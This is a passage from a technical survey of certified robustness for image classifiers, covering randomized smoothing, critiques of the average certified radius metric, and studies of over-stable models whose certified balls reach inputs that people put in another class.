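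The ImageNet gaps probably overstate how loose the certificates are. They include only successful attacks, and the certificate-aware attack failed on 37% of photographs at σ = 0.5. If the typical gap of 127% is a median, fewer than a third of all photographs had a known adversarial example within 2.27R. Cohen and colleagues found one within 2R for more than half, though on a different network and with less noise. In the later study, the altered image also needed its own certificate for the wrong class, which pushes the attack a little further past the boundary.

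### Rare errors in noise, close errors in distance

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) showed that in high dimensions, rare errors are not necessarily far away. A classifier can get 99% of noisy images right and still make errors on images very close to the original.

For a linear classifier, the error rate under Gaussian noise exactly determines the distance from the original image to the nearest error. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the error rate is μ, that distance is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy is only 0.17 from the original, so the nearest error is further away than the copy. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away,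 and the nearest error is at less than a twentieth of that distance.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of this to every classifier. Among all error regions that contain a given share μ of the noisy copies, one with a flat boundary has the fewest other copies within any given distance of it. The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ) if μ is below one half.

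Take the earlier smoothing example, with σ = 0.5 and a base classifier that is right on 99% of noisy copies. The inequality gives these minimum figures:

| Distance | Share of noisy copies with an error of the base classifier within that distance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | at least 9% |
| 1.0 | at least 37% |
| 1.163 | at least 50% |
| 2.0 | at least 95% |

The smoothed classifier's certified radius at the original image, with exact vote shares, is also 1.163. Both results rest on the same worst case, a flat boundary. The certificate guarantees that no perturbation shorter than 1.163 changes the smoothed classifier's majority vote at the original image. The inequality shows that at least half of the noisy copies lie within 1.163 of a point that the base classifier gets wrong. The majority vote can therefore be stable even when many individual votes are easy to change.

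This distance grows only slowly as errors become rarer. With the same σ, raising the limit on the median distance from 1.163 to 2.0 would require cutting the error rate from 1% to about 0.003%, a factor of more than 300. A low error rate in noise is therefore weak evidence that no adversarial perturbation is nearby.

The inequality applies to noisy images, so it does not by itself show that an unaltered photograph has an error nearby. Ford and colleagues tested this experimentally. They found the noise level at which each image had a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance from the unaltered image to the nearest error PGD could find. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, this distance was close to what it would be for a linear classifier with the same error rate. For one photograph of a panda, the model classified only 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". If the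 boundary were flat, the nearest "poodle" image would be at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

Adversarial training and training on noisy images each raised the noise level that the CIFAR-10 network could tolerate and increased the distance to the nearest error found by PGD. Adversarial training had more effect on the distance, and training on noisy images had more effect on the noise tolerance. Unlike a tighter proof, both methods changed the model itself. But noise tolerance and distance do not always increase together. A well-known adversarially trained digit network became more robust to small perturbations without becoming any better at classifying noisy digits.

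Ford and colleagues also tested several ImageNet defences that attackers had already broken, including JPEG compression, removing fine colour detail and randomly resizing the image. None of them improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. This suggests that the defences had made adversarial examples harder to find without making them rarer or moving them further from the original images. Testing on noisy images is much easier than designing a new attack, so it is a useful early check on a new defence, although passing it proves nothing about worst-case perturbations.

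### Counting successful perturbations

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, tried to measure density more directly. They imagined a defence that removes 99% of the successful perturbations around every image. An attack could still succeed on every image, so the defence would score 0% and researchers would call it broken. In the terms used here, density would fall by a factor of 100 while prevalence stayed at 100%.

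Random sampling cannot measure the density of successful perturbations because they are far too rare. Olivier and Raj instead use a restricted attack. In l_2, they choose a random direction and restrict PGD, a strong attack, to perturbations within a certain angle of it. They find the smallest angle at which the attack succeeds, and call the average over 100 directions "adversarial sparsity". The attack usually needs a wider angle when successful perturbations are scarce.

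For l_infinity, the test first raises or lowers every input value by the full budget at random. The attack may then choose the direction of change for only some of the values, and sparsity is the number it must choose to succeed. If the successful combinations of directions were scattered at random, there would be roughly half as many for each additional value the attack needed.

The table gives some of Olivier and Raj's results on CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values. Perturbations were limited to 0.5 in l_2 norm or 8 grey levels in l_infinity norm. They measured sparsity only on images where the attack can succeed.

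| Network or defence | Accuracy under attack (l_2) | Angle needed | Accuracy under attack (l_infinity) | Values needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 10° | 0% | 57 |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 9° | 0% | 81 |
| Spatial smoothing (a blur) | 0% | 8° | 0% | 78 |
| Training on images pasted together from patches | 0% | 16° | 0% | 105 |
| Adversarial training, small network | 67% | 32° | 47% | 277 |
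| Later adversarial training, much larger network | 80% | 31° | 66% | 202 |

The first four rows show that density can change while prevalence stays at 100%. JPEG compression and blurring removed some l_infinity perturbations but left every image vulnerable. Neither helped in l_2, which agrees with the tests in Gaussian noise, since Gaussian noise is tied to l_2 distance. Olivier and Raj therefore argue that technical failures in attacks do not account for all of the apparent strength of broken defences. Their l_infinity results support this, but a defence offers little security against anyone who can run an attack that beats it on every image.

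In the last two rows, the larger network withstood the attack on more images, but its remaining vulnerable images had more successful perturbations in l_infinity. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first protects the images that had few successful perturbations to begin with. Average sparsity over the remaining images would then fall even if no image had become more vulnerable. A fair comparison would measure both networks on the same images.

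Sparsity also depends on how successful perturbations are arranged. If every perturbation that brightens one particular pixel succeeded, half of all perturbations would work. The attack would need no freedom from half of the starting points but might need a great deal from the others, so the average would not show how large the successful region is. Olivier and Raj acknowledge that comparing two models by sparsity assumes the models' successful regions have similar local sizes.

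Where the boundary is nearly flat, the angle adds little information beyond the true radius. For a linear classifier with many inputs, the sine of the angle is about r* divided by the budget. By that formula, the undefended network's 10° would correspond to a true radius of about 0.09, and the small adversarially trained network's 32° to about 0.26 on its vulnerable images. The density of adversarial perturbations can differ from what the distance to the boundary would predict only where the boundary curves or the successful region is small.

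The measurements count only perturbations that use the whole budget, so sparsity did not always fall as the l_2 budget increased. It generally did, but for an adversarially trained network it had a local peak at 0.5, the size used in training. Successful perturbations were easier to find at budgets slightly below 0.5. Olivier and Raj suggest that for some images, training had removed the successful perturbations of length 0.5 but left shorter ones. A certificate at 0.5 would rule this out because it also covers every shorter perturbation.

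## Why an average radius can rise while protection falls

Certified accuracy is measured at one radius at a time, but researchers who compare classifiers often want a single number. Since 2020 many have used the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counting as zero. In the five-image test set from the first section, the four correctly classified images have radii of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The fifth is misclassified and counts as zero, so the ACR is 1.5/5 = 0.3.

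The ACR is also the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. In the same test set, certified accuracy is 60% up to a radius of 0.2, 40% from there to 0.5, and 20% from there to 0.8. The area is 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.06, which is again 0.3. A low, wide curve can have a larger area than a high, narrow one. Model A from the earlier comparison certifies 90 of 100 photographs at a radius of 0.4, and model B certifies 60 at 0.8, so their ACRs are 0.36 and 0.48. B has the higher average, but it guarantees 30 fewer correct answers against attackers limited to 0.3.

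Adding noise can have the same effect. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, give these ImageNet results for Gaussian training, the standard method of adding noise to the training images:

| Noise level | ACR | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 0.476 | 66.7% | 49.4% | 0% |
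| σ = 0.5 | 0.733 | 57.2% | 45.8% | 37.2% |
| σ = 1 | 0.875 | 43.6% | 37.8% | 32.6% |

From the first row to the last, the ACR rises by 84%, but the share of photographs certified at a radius of 0.5 falls by almost 12 percentage points. All of the extra area comes from larger radii, which cannot be certified at σ = 0.25 because of the sampling ceiling.

### A classifier that always gives the same answer

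Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that ignores its input can reach an arbitrarily large ACR. It always returns the most common class, so with K classes it is right on at least 1/K of the test set. It gives every noisy copy of an input the same label, so each correctly classified input gets the largest radius that the number of copies can certify. The ACR is therefore at least that radius divided by K, and it grows without limit as the number of copies increases.

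For a classifier that ignores its input, the average certified radius (ACR) grows extremely slowly with the number of noisy copies. With ten classes and σ = 1, the classifier would need about 4 × 10^17 copies per image to match 0.844, the best ACR in the study's CIFAR-10 results. Raising σ is a much easier way to increase the ACR, because noise doesn't change this classifier's output. With the usual 100,000 copies, σ = 2.3 is enough. Researchers normally compare methods at the same σ, which prevents anyone from improving a method's ranking just by raising σ.

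A smaller example shows that the problem also arises with realistic numbers of copies. Take a test set with two equally common classes, and let σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier always gives the same answer. The other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, so its majority vote is always correct. Sun and colleagues calculated the first three rows of this table, and the last follows from the same formulas:

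| Noisy copies per image | ACR, always the same answer | ACR, right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.90 | 1.26 |

The ranking reverses twice as the number of copies increases. With 50 copies, a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of 0.871 on p_A and a radius of 1.13. The constant classifier gets half the images right, so its ACR is 0.565. With more copies, the radius from a unanimous vote keeps growing, while the radius from a 90% vote never exceeds Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The constant classifier therefore always has the higher ACR beyond 200 copies.

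With 200 copies, the second classifier protects every image up to a radius of 0.909. The first protects half the images up to 1.826 and misclassifies the other half even without an attack. The first classifier could be like a spam filter that lets every message through.

Studies use different numbers of copies. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000, which lowers the sampling ceiling, so their averages are not comparable with those from 100,000. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies than usual are enough for models that answer questions about images, with little loss.

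### Easy and hard inputs

An input is easy for a smoothed classifier if the base classifier labels nearly all of its noisy copies correctly, and hard if it labels fewer than half correctly. The table shows how much the certified radius grows at σ = 1 when p_A, the share of copies labeled correctly, increases. It uses exact values of p_A.

| Change in p_A | Radius gained |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
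| 0.5 to 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 0.76 to 0.9 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 1.04 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.76 |

Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 corrects 9 votes in every thousand and adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76, which corrects 760. A small increase very close to p_A = 1 adds more than 1,000 times as much radius as the same increase near 0.5. An increase that leaves p_A below 0.5 adds nothing, so a developer who tunes a model for average certified radius (ACR) has little reason to work on hard inputs.

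This alone does not show that the average misjudges protection, because an image whose radius grows from 2.3 to 3.0 gains as much certified distance as one whose radius grows from 0 to 0.7. Sun and colleagues also point out that easy inputs are not necessarily easier to improve. The average is flawed because it counts the two gains equally, even though they differ in the protection they add. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 2.3 already covers many changes that people can see. An image with a radius of 0 may be misclassified without any attack, and a radius of 0.7 would protect it from many changes that people would miss.

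### What happened to hard inputs

Sun and colleagues compared Gaussian training with five methods that researchers had developed to improve on it. Two of them, MACER and SmoothAdv, appeared earlier. Consistency trains the network to give similar answers on different noisy copies, SmoothMix trains on blends of ordinary and adversarial images, and CAT-RS uses different training penalties for easy and hard inputs. These are the CIFAR-10 results at σ = 1, with certified accuracy at five radii:

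| Training method | ACR | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5% | 44.1% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| Consistency | 0.757 | 45.7% | 42.0% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 16.6% |
| MACER | 0.760 | 39.5% | 36.9% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 18.6% |
| SmoothMix | 0.788 | 42.4% | 39.4% | 36.7% | 30.0% | 18.6% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.790 | 43.7% | 40.3% | 36.9% | 30.5% | 18.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 40.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |

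All five methods have a much higher ACR than Gaussian training but classify fewer images correctly. MACER raises ACR by 42% but lowers ordinary accuracy by 12 percentage points. The gains at large radii are real, since about three times as many images have a certified radius of 2.0. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress, but object that a face recognition system could have a high ACR while consistently failing on some people's faces.

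To see which images influence training most, they measured the gradients that easy and hard images produce in networks trained at σ = 0.5. A larger gradient changes the network's weights more. With Gaussian training, the average gradient for easy images was 0.45 times as large as that for hard images. With CAT-RS, it was 4.28 times as large. The ratio does not follow the ACR exactly, since Consistency has a higher ACR than SmoothAdv but a lower ratio.

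The losses were smaller on ImageNet. At σ = 0.5, SmoothMix raised the ACR from 0.733 to 0.846 but lowered ordinary accuracy from 57.2% to 54.6%. At σ = 1, CAT-RS showed no loss. It matched the 43.6% ordinary accuracy of Gaussian training and had higher certified accuracy at every other radius in the comparison. The average radius can therefore rise without reducing protection for hard inputs.

The average certified radius (ACR) has also influenced which methods count as progress. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on general smoothing methods from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten claimed to be the new state of the art, and eight of those reported the ACR. Seven of the eight made the claim without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

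### A record average from fewer images

Sun and colleagues then asked whether they could raise the ACR by concentrating on easy images. They made three changes to Gaussian training on CIFAR-10:

1. After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes through the training data, they discarded every image on which p_A was below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ.
2. They showed the network images with larger estimated radii more often.
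3. They adjusted the noise on each image, without changing its length, until the network made a mistake, so that even easy images had something left to teach.

The best earlier results in this table are those of CAT-RS:

| Noise level | Training images kept | Best earlier ACR | New ACR | Mean of three new runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 91% | 0.562 | 0.564 | 0.561 |
| σ = 0.5 | 80% | 0.757 | 0.760 | 0.759 |
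| σ = 1 | 58% | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.843 |

The method sets a clear record only at σ = 1. At σ = 0.25, the mean of its three runs is slightly below the earlier best. On ImageNet, without the second change, it achieved 85% to 96% of the best rival's gain over Gaussian training.

The other two changes contributed more to the record ACR than discarding images did. At σ = 1, discarding alone raised the ACR from 0.534 to 0.665 and lowered ordinary accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%. The other two changes together, without discarding, raised the ACR to 0.818, which already beats CAT-RS. At σ = 0.25, discarding alone barely lowered accuracy and raised certified accuracy at every radius above zero that the network could certify. The experiment is still strong evidence against the ACR as a measure of general robustness, because a network ranked first after its developers discarded 42% of the training images.

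### Medians and shares have similar problems

A median radius is less sensitive than an average to a few very large radii, but it can also rise while accuracy falls. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to language models that detect attacks in network traffic. On one dataset, raising σ from 0.5 to 1 increased the median radius from 0.762 to 0.958, while certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 fell from 79% to 67%. On another, the median was 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826 at the three noise levels. Each value is the largest radius that 200 noisy copies can certify at that noise level, so these medians reflect only σ and the number of copies.

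An average radius can be even more misleading if it includes the radii of wrong predictions. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025), which concerns databases of linked facts, gives a formula for the ACR that does not require predictions to be correct. Without that requirement, the constant classifier in the two-class example with 200 copies would score 1.826 instead of 0.913.

*It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2023) shows that the median certified radius can rise while accuracy falls. For each ImageNet photograph, the paper uses the largest radius that any of three formulas gave. When the noise level σ increased from 1 to 5, the median radius rose from 1.59 to 2.07, while the share of photographs the network classified correctly fell from 43% to 9%. At σ = 5, 91% of photographs had a radius above 0.05,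 so at least 82% of all photographs had a certificate for a wrong answer.

### Curves, distributions and single inputs

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii for a fixed sampling budget, using the best σ for each radius, to show what a training method can achieve.

If the number of copies may vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of p_A, estimated from many copies. Anyone can then work out certified accuracy for fewer copies without running the network again. For example, with σ = 1 and 100 copies at 99% confidence, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a p_A of at least 0.81. Their record model reaches that on 31.6% of CIFAR-10 images, which is therefore its expected certified accuracy, compared with 36.5% for 100,000 copies at 99.9% confidence.

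By this measure, one model is better than another only if it has more images above every value of p_A from 0.5 to 1. At σ = 1, the record model is better than MACER. But in many pairs neither model is better, so the distribution cannot rank all the models. Gaussian training is always best between 0.5 and about 0.65, and at σ = 0.5 the record model is the worst of all below 0.75.

Neither a curve nor a distribution shows which inputs a model protects. Two models could each certify half of a test set with no certified image in common. Cullen and colleagues argue that this matters because attackers may target individual inputs, so they compare certification formulas input by input. With smoothing, an input's radius depends only on σ and the vote shares of the top two classes. Each input can therefore be plotted as a point in a triangle of possible vote shares (the "simplex" of their paper's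 title). Which formula gives the larger radius may depend on where in the triangle the input falls.

On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the new formula had a median radius of 0.35, compared with 0.77 for the usual simplified formula, σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The median doesn't show that the new formula gave the largest radius for 11% of photographs. Taking the largest valid radius for each photograph adds almost no computation, because all the formulas use the same votes.

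The practical gain is limited because Cohen and colleagues' full formula is already tight for the two vote shares, so a certifier who uses it with the same estimates doesn't need to combine the other formulas. But the argument for looking at individual inputs still holds, and it also applies to comparing models. A developer replacing a model could count how many inputs gain protection and how many lose it.

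### What researchers report now

Some papers published since the critique still report an average radius, but alongside other measures. Hedayatnia and colleagues claimed a state-of-the-art ACR of 2.886 on handwritten digits and described ACR as an indication of overall robustness, though they also published certified accuracy at several radii. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports a mean certified radius for a model that estimates people's ages. Adding more noise raised the mean but made the estimates less accurate. The paper answers part of the objection by plotting the two together.

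Other recent work relies on certified accuracy. *CEAR* (2026) reports full certified accuracy curves at several noise levels, and *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy at preset radii. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) also check separately for inflated radii on inputs where the vote is close, since small errors there can decide whether an input gets a certificate.

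### Choosing between crossing curves

The CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5 show what a choice between two models involves. The table gives certified accuracy for Gaussian training, with an ACR of 0.562, and for Sun and colleagues' record model, with an ACR of 0.760:

| Radius | Even change, in grey levels | Gaussian training | Record model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68.7% | 59.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 57.6% | 54.8% |
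| 0.5 | 2.3 | 45.7% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 | 4.6 | 23.7% | 38.9% |
| 1.75 | 8.1 | 4.8% | 23.0% |

The curves cross at a radius of about 0.35. Gaussian training guarantees more correct answers against attackers limited to perturbations smaller than that, even though its ACR is 26% lower, while the record model guarantees more against stronger attackers.

The share of inputs that attackers alter also matters, as it did for models A and B. At an attack budget of 0.25, Gaussian training guarantees more correct answers whatever the share. At a budget of 0.5, the record model is the better choice only if attackers alter more than 71% of the images. That threshold falls to 38% at a budget of 1.0 and 34% at 1.75.

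The ACR is most defensible as a measure when the user has no idea how strong attackers will be. If every budget from 0 to the ceiling of 1.9 is equally likely, the expected share of attacked images with a guaranteed correct answer is the ACR divided by 1.9, which is 30% for Gaussian training and 40% for the record model. But if budgets are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the shares are about 57% and 55%, so Gaussian training ranks higher.

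The radius at which one model's certified accuracy overtakes another's depends on which two models are compared. In their later work on dual smoothing, Sun and colleagues tested one diffusion-based classifier at two noise levels. At a radius of 0.5, it certified 57% of CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25 and 49% with σ = 0.5. The higher noise level did better at larger radii, certifying 38% against 35% at 0.75 and 29% against 0% at 1.0. The lower noise level is therefore the better choice for a user who expects attacks of size 0.5, but not for one who expects attacks of size 1.0.

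## When a certified radius is too large

Larger radii score better on both certified accuracy and the average certified radius, with no upper limit. But a large enough ball contains inputs that people would put in another class, such as the street scene from earlier with its traffic light turned from red to green. The certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball, so it would be wrong for those inputs.

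Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. The perturbation changes the true class but not the model's prediction, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. A model that makes this error is over-stable.

A certified radius that is too large can help an attacker. Suppose a photo-sharing service has a certified filter for banned images, and an attacker starts from a harmless photograph with a large certified radius. If the attacker can paint something banned into the photograph while keeping the change within that radius, the certificate guarantees that the filter will let the altered image through.

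### The distance to the nearest change of class

Let O(x) be the class that people give to an input x, with the symbol ⊥ for inputs that they cannot put in any class. If the true class of x is y, the distance to the nearest true class change is

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }.

The definition leaves out unrecognisable images because no answer is correct for them, so keeping the old answer does not count as an error.

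Let ε*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input of another class. If a model classifies x correctly and has a certified radius larger than ε*(x), the certificate proves that the model gives that nearest input the same label as x, which is a mistake. A model that agreed with people on every recognisable input would have a true robust radius of at most ε*(x) at each x. Any model whose average certified radius exceeds the average of ε*(x) over the test set must therefore be wrong about some recognisable inputs. A certified radius below ε*(x) does not rule out this kind of mistake, because the true radius may be larger.

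Nobody can compute ε*(x), because it depends on human judgement. Researchers can only find upper bounds on it, by altering the image until people put it in a different class.

### Why no single radius is right

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if every input of the same class as an input x is closer to x than every input of another class. The l_p norms do not meet this definition. In one ImageNet photograph, the researchers replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, which changed the image by an l_2 distance of 19. In another, they replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry, a distance of 22. Adding random noise of the same size to each original photograph leaves the animal easy to recognise.

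This forces a choice on anyone who trains or certifies for a fixed radius. Brightening every value in a 224×224 photograph of a goldfinch by 13 grey levels moves it a distance of 19.8, but the photograph still shows a goldfinch. With a radius below 19, the brightened photograph lies outside the ball, and the model may misclassify it. Raising the radius to 20 brings it inside, but the ball then also contains the pineapple, which the model would have to classify as a goldfinch.

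The argument counts against using a single radius as the goal. A classifier could still get both photographs right if the region it labels "goldfinch" were not a ball, so the argument does not rule out a good classifier.

A better distance would help, but Lemma 4 of the same paper states that constructing a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that agrees with people on every input. The proof constructs each from the other. Given an aligned distance, we could keep one example of each class and give each new input the class of its nearest example. This would always be correct, because alignment makes the example from the input's own class the nearest. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we could get an aligned distance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives them the same class and 1 if it doesn't.

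Perfect alignment is very demanding, though, because it requires every picture of a cat to be closer to every other picture of a cat than to a picture of anything else. For a certificate to be harmless, the certified ball only has to avoid reaching another class, and a ball in an l_p norm can do that if its radius is small enough.

### Redrawing digits inside the certified ball

The same five researchers had tried the idea a year earlier in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019). They describe a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. It resists most l_infinity perturbations because few of them push a pixel across the midpoint. But rounding also erases a grey stroke with a brightness of 0.45, which a person can see. The paper shows a 1 and a 4 that become identical after rounding.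 The researchers also ran the first version of the human study below, with a budget of 0.3.

Tramèr and colleagues added a budget of 0.4, images edited by hand and a certified model. Their automatic l_infinity method has three steps:

1. Take training digits of other classes, and rotate, shift, shear and resize them slightly.
2. Choose the one closest to the original digit, looking only at classes that tend to give convincing results. For a 1, these are 4 and 7.
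3. Move each pixel of the original towards the chosen digit, by no more than the budget.

With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can fade a white stroke to 60% brightness and draw a new one at 40%. At 0.5, they could turn every digit into the same plain grey, so no classifier could be both accurate and robust.

A second method limited the number of changed pixels (the l_0 norm) but let each pixel change by any amount. It grouped the differences between the two digits into clusters and used an image generator to judge which clusters were needed. The successful images differed from the originals in a median of 25 of their 784 pixels. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an editor that enforced the limits.

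Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new class. Everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

| Altered digits | Share that people put in a new class |
|---|---|
| l_0, automatic | 55% |
| l_infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| l_infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l_infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
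| l_infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The certified model is proven to return the test set's label for at least 87% of digits under any l_infinity perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic images at that budget, its output matched the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct, but it is a mistake to read 87% as accuracy under attack, because that assumes the original label still applies.

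Models without certificates were over-stable too. On the automatically generated images at a budget of 0.4 that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time and an adversarially trained one 16%. Binary-ABS, a model with a reported accuracy of 60% under attack at this budget, agreed 8% of the time. These percentages come from only a few dozen images, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with increasing budgets, and agreement fell as the budget rose.

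Over-stability extended to larger perturbations than the protection did. A network trained at 0.3 kept 92% accuracy under attack at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4. A network trained at 0.2 was more over-stable than an undefended one on images altered by 0.3 or more.

### Why test accuracy does not reveal it

The standard digit images are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so the test set contains nothing like the altered digits. A model can therefore do well by relying on a pattern that people would not use. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is generally a poor indicator of whether a digit is an 8, but in this dataset it is fairly informative and remains so under perturbations of 0.4.

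Tramèr and colleagues analyse a simple model of this effect in which the true class is the sign of one feature, which is always −0.5 or 0.5. A second feature is always −1 or 1. It is generally almost unrelated to the class, but in a tidied-up dataset it matches the class 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the second feature has 99% accuracy on this dataset, even under l_infinity perturbations of 0.99. But a perturbation slightly larger than 0.5 can change the true class without changing this classifier's output. A classifier that uses the first feature is always right and has a radius of 0.5. The worse classifier would therefore have the higher certified accuracy at radii above 0.5.

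Such patterns become less useful when the training images vary more. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that they had rotated and shifted before perturbing them, and the networks' labels matched people's more often. Networks trained for large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

Over-stability is easier to measure when the true class follows from a known formula. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) uses artificial networks of linked items, generated by a rule that determines how likely each class is. Classifiers on these networks kept their predictions well after changes to the links had altered the true class. A considerable part of what standard tests would count as robustness was over-stability.

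### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the l_infinity distance from each training image to the nearest one in another class in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. The table gives the smallest distances in grey levels, after they removed a few duplicated or very noisy images from the last two datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains images from nine groups of animal classes, shrunk here to 64×64 pixels.

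| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 25.5 | 188 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 27 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 23 |

Certified balls for different classes cannot overlap, so two correctly classified images from different classes with equal radii can each be certified only up to half the distance between them. Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can reach this limit. If all classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier can give each input the class of the nearest data point. An image perturbed by less than r is then still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

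They conclude that accuracy and robustness need not conflict at the usual perturbation sizes. They trained some neural networks with the test images included to show that networks can achieve both, and these kept at least 99.9% accuracy under attack on the first three datasets. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) applies the same kind of measurement to random corruptions.

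However, these are distances between images in a dataset, whereas ε*(x) concerns every image that people can recognise. For digits, half the smallest distance is 94 grey levels, or 0.37, but people put 26% of the hand-edited digits in a new class at 0.3. A classifier could therefore reach Yang and colleagues' limit on every digit in the dataset and still be over-stable around many of them.

Their figures also show that l_infinity distance is only loosely related to class. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from an image to the nearest image of another class is 0.479, compared with 0.476 when they assigned the labels at random. So the nearest image of another class is hardly further away than the nearest image of any kind. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that even when classes are well separated, an image may be closer to an image from another class than to any image from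 its own.

In l_2, Goodfellow found a 4 and a 9 that are only 2.83 apart, while random noise that leaves a 4 perfectly readable has a length of 4.8. In l_infinity, the noise measures 0.3, which is less than the 0.76 between the closest pair of different digits. The comparison excludes 1s, many of which look like 7s. Goodfellow therefore preferred l_infinity for digits, but the human study shows that perturbations of up to 0.3 are not entirely safe there either.

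### How people label perturbed photographs

The best evidence for CIFAR-10 comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They attacked a very robust network with a budget of 8 grey levels, and it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and the AI model GPT-4 labelled those 2,629 attacked images. The researchers judged 727 of them invalid because too few of the four labellers could identify the original class. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the human labellers chose the same wrong class as the network.

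For about 280 images, or 3% of the test set, a change of 8 grey levels appears to be enough to reach another class. A model certified at 8 grey levels on those images would be over-stable. The figure is imprecise because only three members of the team labelled the images, and other attacks might raise it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the whole attacked test set, and they recommend removing invalid images from the benchmark.

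Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, gives two more examples at the same budget. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly agreed with the model in seeing an altered image of a house as a road and an altered image of the sea as a mountain. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with the larger study.

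Such changes of class are much rarer than visible changes. Observers in Redgrave and Czajka's study recognised that more than 80% of images with perturbations of 8 grey levels had been altered. Larger perturbations are more likely to change the class. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments in which perturbations of 25 grey levels reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and 32 were enough to blend one class into another. Two defences published around that time aimed for robustness to perturbations of 32 grey levels.

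In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) tested how much an image can change before people stop recognising it, using perturbations that leave the model's correct answer in place. Five people identified 88% of CIFAR-10 images at an l_2 length of 2.5, about as many as without any perturbation. They identified 63% at a length of 5 and 8% at 16, while the model remained correct on all of them. At 16 people usually answered "cannot tell", so the images had become unrecognisable rather than moved to another class. By the definition above, the model's unchanged answer is not an error, although few users would want a confident answer about such an image. Adversarial training did not stop the model from giving such answers.

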